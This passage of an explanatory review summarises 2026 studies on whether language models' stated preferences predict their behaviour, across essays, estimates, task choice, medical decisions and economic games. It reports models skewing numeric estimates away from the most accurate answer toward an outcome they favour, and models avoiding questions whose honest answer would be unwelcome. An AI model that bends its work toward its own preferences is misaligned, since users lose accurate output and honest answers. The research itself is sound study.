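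Slama and colleagues also tested whether the models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts more accurately when told that correct answers would earn money for a recipient they preferred. Two models did better for preferred recipients, one tended to do worse for them, and two showed no clear effect. The differences were tiny. One model's accuracy was 88.9 per cent for its least preferred recipients and 89.5 per cent for its most preferred. On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect, but they compared only ten recipients per model and could easily have missed a small one.

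The results for task performance fit those of Zhou and Ackerman. Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training to be helpful may override a model's preferences, in which case they could reappear when it is less clear how to be helpful. Or the preferences may be associations learned from the training data, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but too shallow to affect much else. Their data don't distinguish between these explanations.

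### When the model controls the outcome

In an essay competition, a model can't be sure that better writing will win. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave models direct control over the outcome. They asked, for example, how many spots all living giraffes have in total. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the model's estimate exceeded a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. In other runs, the researchers reversed the rule. They set the threshold at the model's median answer without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side about half the time.

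The prompt asked for the most accurate estimate possible, but Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates on the side that led to the good outcome about 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58 per cent of the time. So outcomes can affect the quality of a model's work, at least when one outcome is bad and the model can choose between them by picking a number.

This doesn't show that an ordering predicts what a model does elsewhere, because Betley and colleagues inferred the preference for good causes from the estimates themselves. The effect also doesn't seem to depend on the outcome being important, since it was about as strong when the only thing at stake was whether the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked.

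Another experiment did measure preferences beforehand. Models rated leisure activities and, in separate conversations, had to choose at random between two of those activities for a group of visitors to Los Angeles. The correlation between a model's ratings and its supposedly random choices was about 0.8 for GPT-5.5 and 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.8. It nearly disappeared for both models when they could use a coin-flipping tool.

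Here the ordering predicts the models' choices even though the user had asked for choices free of preferences. But the models' ratings of how good each activity would be for the user predicted GPT-5.5's choices almost as well as the ordering did, and Claude's slightly better. Claude may have been choosing what it thought was good for the user instead of what it preferred.

Betley and colleagues also told models to send money with a payment tool that always failed. All the models they tested kept trying longer for some recipients than for others. The experiment was small and exploratory, but persistence may be better evidence of motivation than prose style, because a model that cares about a payment has an obvious reason to try again.

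### Doing the task one has chosen

A person can have strong views about which jobs to take and still do every job equally well. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) studied which tasks AI models choose. They offered 20 models from ten developers two tasks at a time, and each model had to start on the one it picked.

In one experiment, the models chose between doing a certain number of items and doing twice as many. They chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The comparison accounted for output length, so a general preference for writing less doesn't explain the difference. The difference was larger in more capable models.

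In another experiment, the models chose which questions to answer. Some questions came from Quora. The researchers based others, which they called "leisure" questions, on texts that models had produced when free to write anything. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every other category. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. A typical model would choose a question from its most preferred category over one from its least preferred about 97 per cent of the time.

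When choosing between professional tasks, the models tended to favour scientific and technical services and avoid real estate. In the experiments with questions and professional tasks, more capable models had stronger preferences. They also produced fewer cycles, but this was partly due to weaker models that often chose an option because of its position. Without the models with a strong position bias, the trend remained for questions but was no longer clear for professional tasks.

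Wang and colleagues compare their design to economic experiments in which people receive what they choose. People have a reason to choose carefully because they care about what they get. A model has that reason only if it cares which task it does, which the experiment is partly meant to test. Still, the model's choices affect what it does next, so they are better evidence than answers about imaginary events.

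The leisure questions come closest to a test of transfer, since what the models wrote freely predicted what they later chose. But the models may have liked these questions partly because they were better written. The models generally preferred well-written questions, and a language model helped write the leisure questions, whereas people wrote the ones from Quora.

The models' free writing was also a poor guide to what they did with a computer they could use freely. In 400 essays on topics of their own choice, 84 per cent had a contemplative tone, whichever model wrote them. But when the researchers gave the models web access and a command line, their interests diverged. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

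These findings don't contradict those of Zhou and Ackerman, who assigned the tasks and measured how well the models did them. They also used orderings of events in the world, while Wang and colleagues tested preferences about the model's own activities. A model could have dispositions that affect what it does and separate opinions about distant events that have little effect on its behavior.

### Measuring beliefs separately

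Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried to separate models' beliefs from their values by asking about the beliefs directly. They gave four models descriptions of patients. In one conversation, the model estimated the probability p that the patient had a certain condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The expected costs of these decisions are:

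- Diagnosing: (1 − p) × cost of a false positive
- Ruling out: p × cost of a false negative
- Deferring: a fixed cost

Suppose a false positive has a loss of 1, and a model rules the condition out when p is below 0.125, diagnoses it when p is above 0.5 and otherwise defers. At p = 0.5, diagnosing and deferring must have the same expected loss, so deferring has a loss of 0.5. At p = 0.125, ruling out and deferring must have the same expected loss, so a false negative has a loss of 0.5 / 0.125 = 4. Real models don't switch at exact thresholds, so Yamin and colleagues used the logit formula for noisy choices.

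The fitted costs and stated probabilities together accounted for between 61 and 82 per cent of each model's decisions. The figure fell to between 24 and 58 per cent when the researchers used the costs that the models said they applied, so the models' descriptions of their own priorities were a poor guide to their decisions. But a high score doesn't always mean that a model weighed the costs, because some models almost always deferred, and setting the cost of deferring to zero fits that behaviour perfectly.

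The researchers then added the model's own probability estimate to the prompt. The estimate contained no new evidence about the patient, but the models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. This makes it harder to interpret the fitted costs as values, because the costs of mistakes shouldn't depend on whether the prompt includes the model's own estimate.

The researchers also predicted how much the model's decisions would improve if the prompt supplied the correct probabilities and the model's costs stayed the same. These predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.75 only after the researchers fitted new costs to the new decisions, so that figure measures fit to decisions already observed. Predictions about prompts that told the model which costs to use had a correlation of 0.56.

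The method assumes that a model acts on the probability it reports. Suppose the model in the example reports 0.5 but acts as if the probability were 0.7. Then the cost of deferring is 0.3, not 0.5. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors in the reported probabilities hardly changed the fitted costs, but random errors don't simulate a constant gap between the probability a model reports and the one it acts on. Yamin and colleagues also assume that models tend to make the less costly decision. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result implies that some such assumption is unavoidable.

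### Generous, or selfish with foresight?

In games with several rounds, an observer also has to tell whether a choice reflects the agent's values or its planning. Suppose each token the agent contributes to a common project returns 0.4 tokens to the agent and 0.8 to its partner. The agent loses 0.6 tokens by contributing one, so the contribution looks generous. But if the partner copies the agent's last move, the agent gets 0.8 tokens back in the next round. A selfish agent that plans ahead will contribute too, unless it discounts the next round's tokens by more than a quarter.

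In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated preferences and planning together. They had three models play a game like this one and two others, in which players try to prevent a collective loss or share a resource that can run out. They assume that a model's utility, apart from its scale, has the form

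U = m × [(1 − a)X + aY] − q × |X − Y| + e × E,

where X is the model's earnings, Y its partner's earnings and E the effect on the environment. The weight a measures concern for the partner, q dislike of inequality, e concern for the environment and m the importance of earnings. Further parameters allow the model to ignore or discount later rounds, repeat its last move or choose at random.

Abels and colleagues also estimated the weights from 15 sets of one-off choices, most of them adapted from research on people. In those choices the models weighted their partner's earnings roughly as much as their own, so a was about 0.5, but it was close to zero in all three games. The models also earned more for themselves in the final round than the one-off choices had predicted. Poor planning can't explain that difference, because there were no later rounds to plan for.

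Preferences transferred better from one game to another. The researchers told the models to play characters with specified priorities, then used the parameters from one game to predict moves in another. The predictions were generally at least as accurate as those from a benchmark based on those priorities and the assumption of perfect play.

The researchers had written the priorities themselves, so they could also check the estimates. Within each game, estimated and intended weights correlated at about 0.9, but individual weights could be far off. Characters written to care only about the environment had an average estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss and 0.42 in the one about sharing a resource.

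These estimates rely on the assumed utility formula. If a model chose actions to reward partners who had cooperated, that motive would have to show up in one of the formula's four weights or be counted as an error in the model's decisions. The researchers also told the models exactly how their partners would behave. This removed most of the uncertainty about the models' beliefs, but the study doesn't show how the method would work with unpredictable partners. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting all the parameters together doesn't guarantee a unique division between preferences and decision errors. Their predictions for a new game carried over the models' planning habits along with the preferences, so the success of those predictions doesn't show that the preferences would have transferred on their own.
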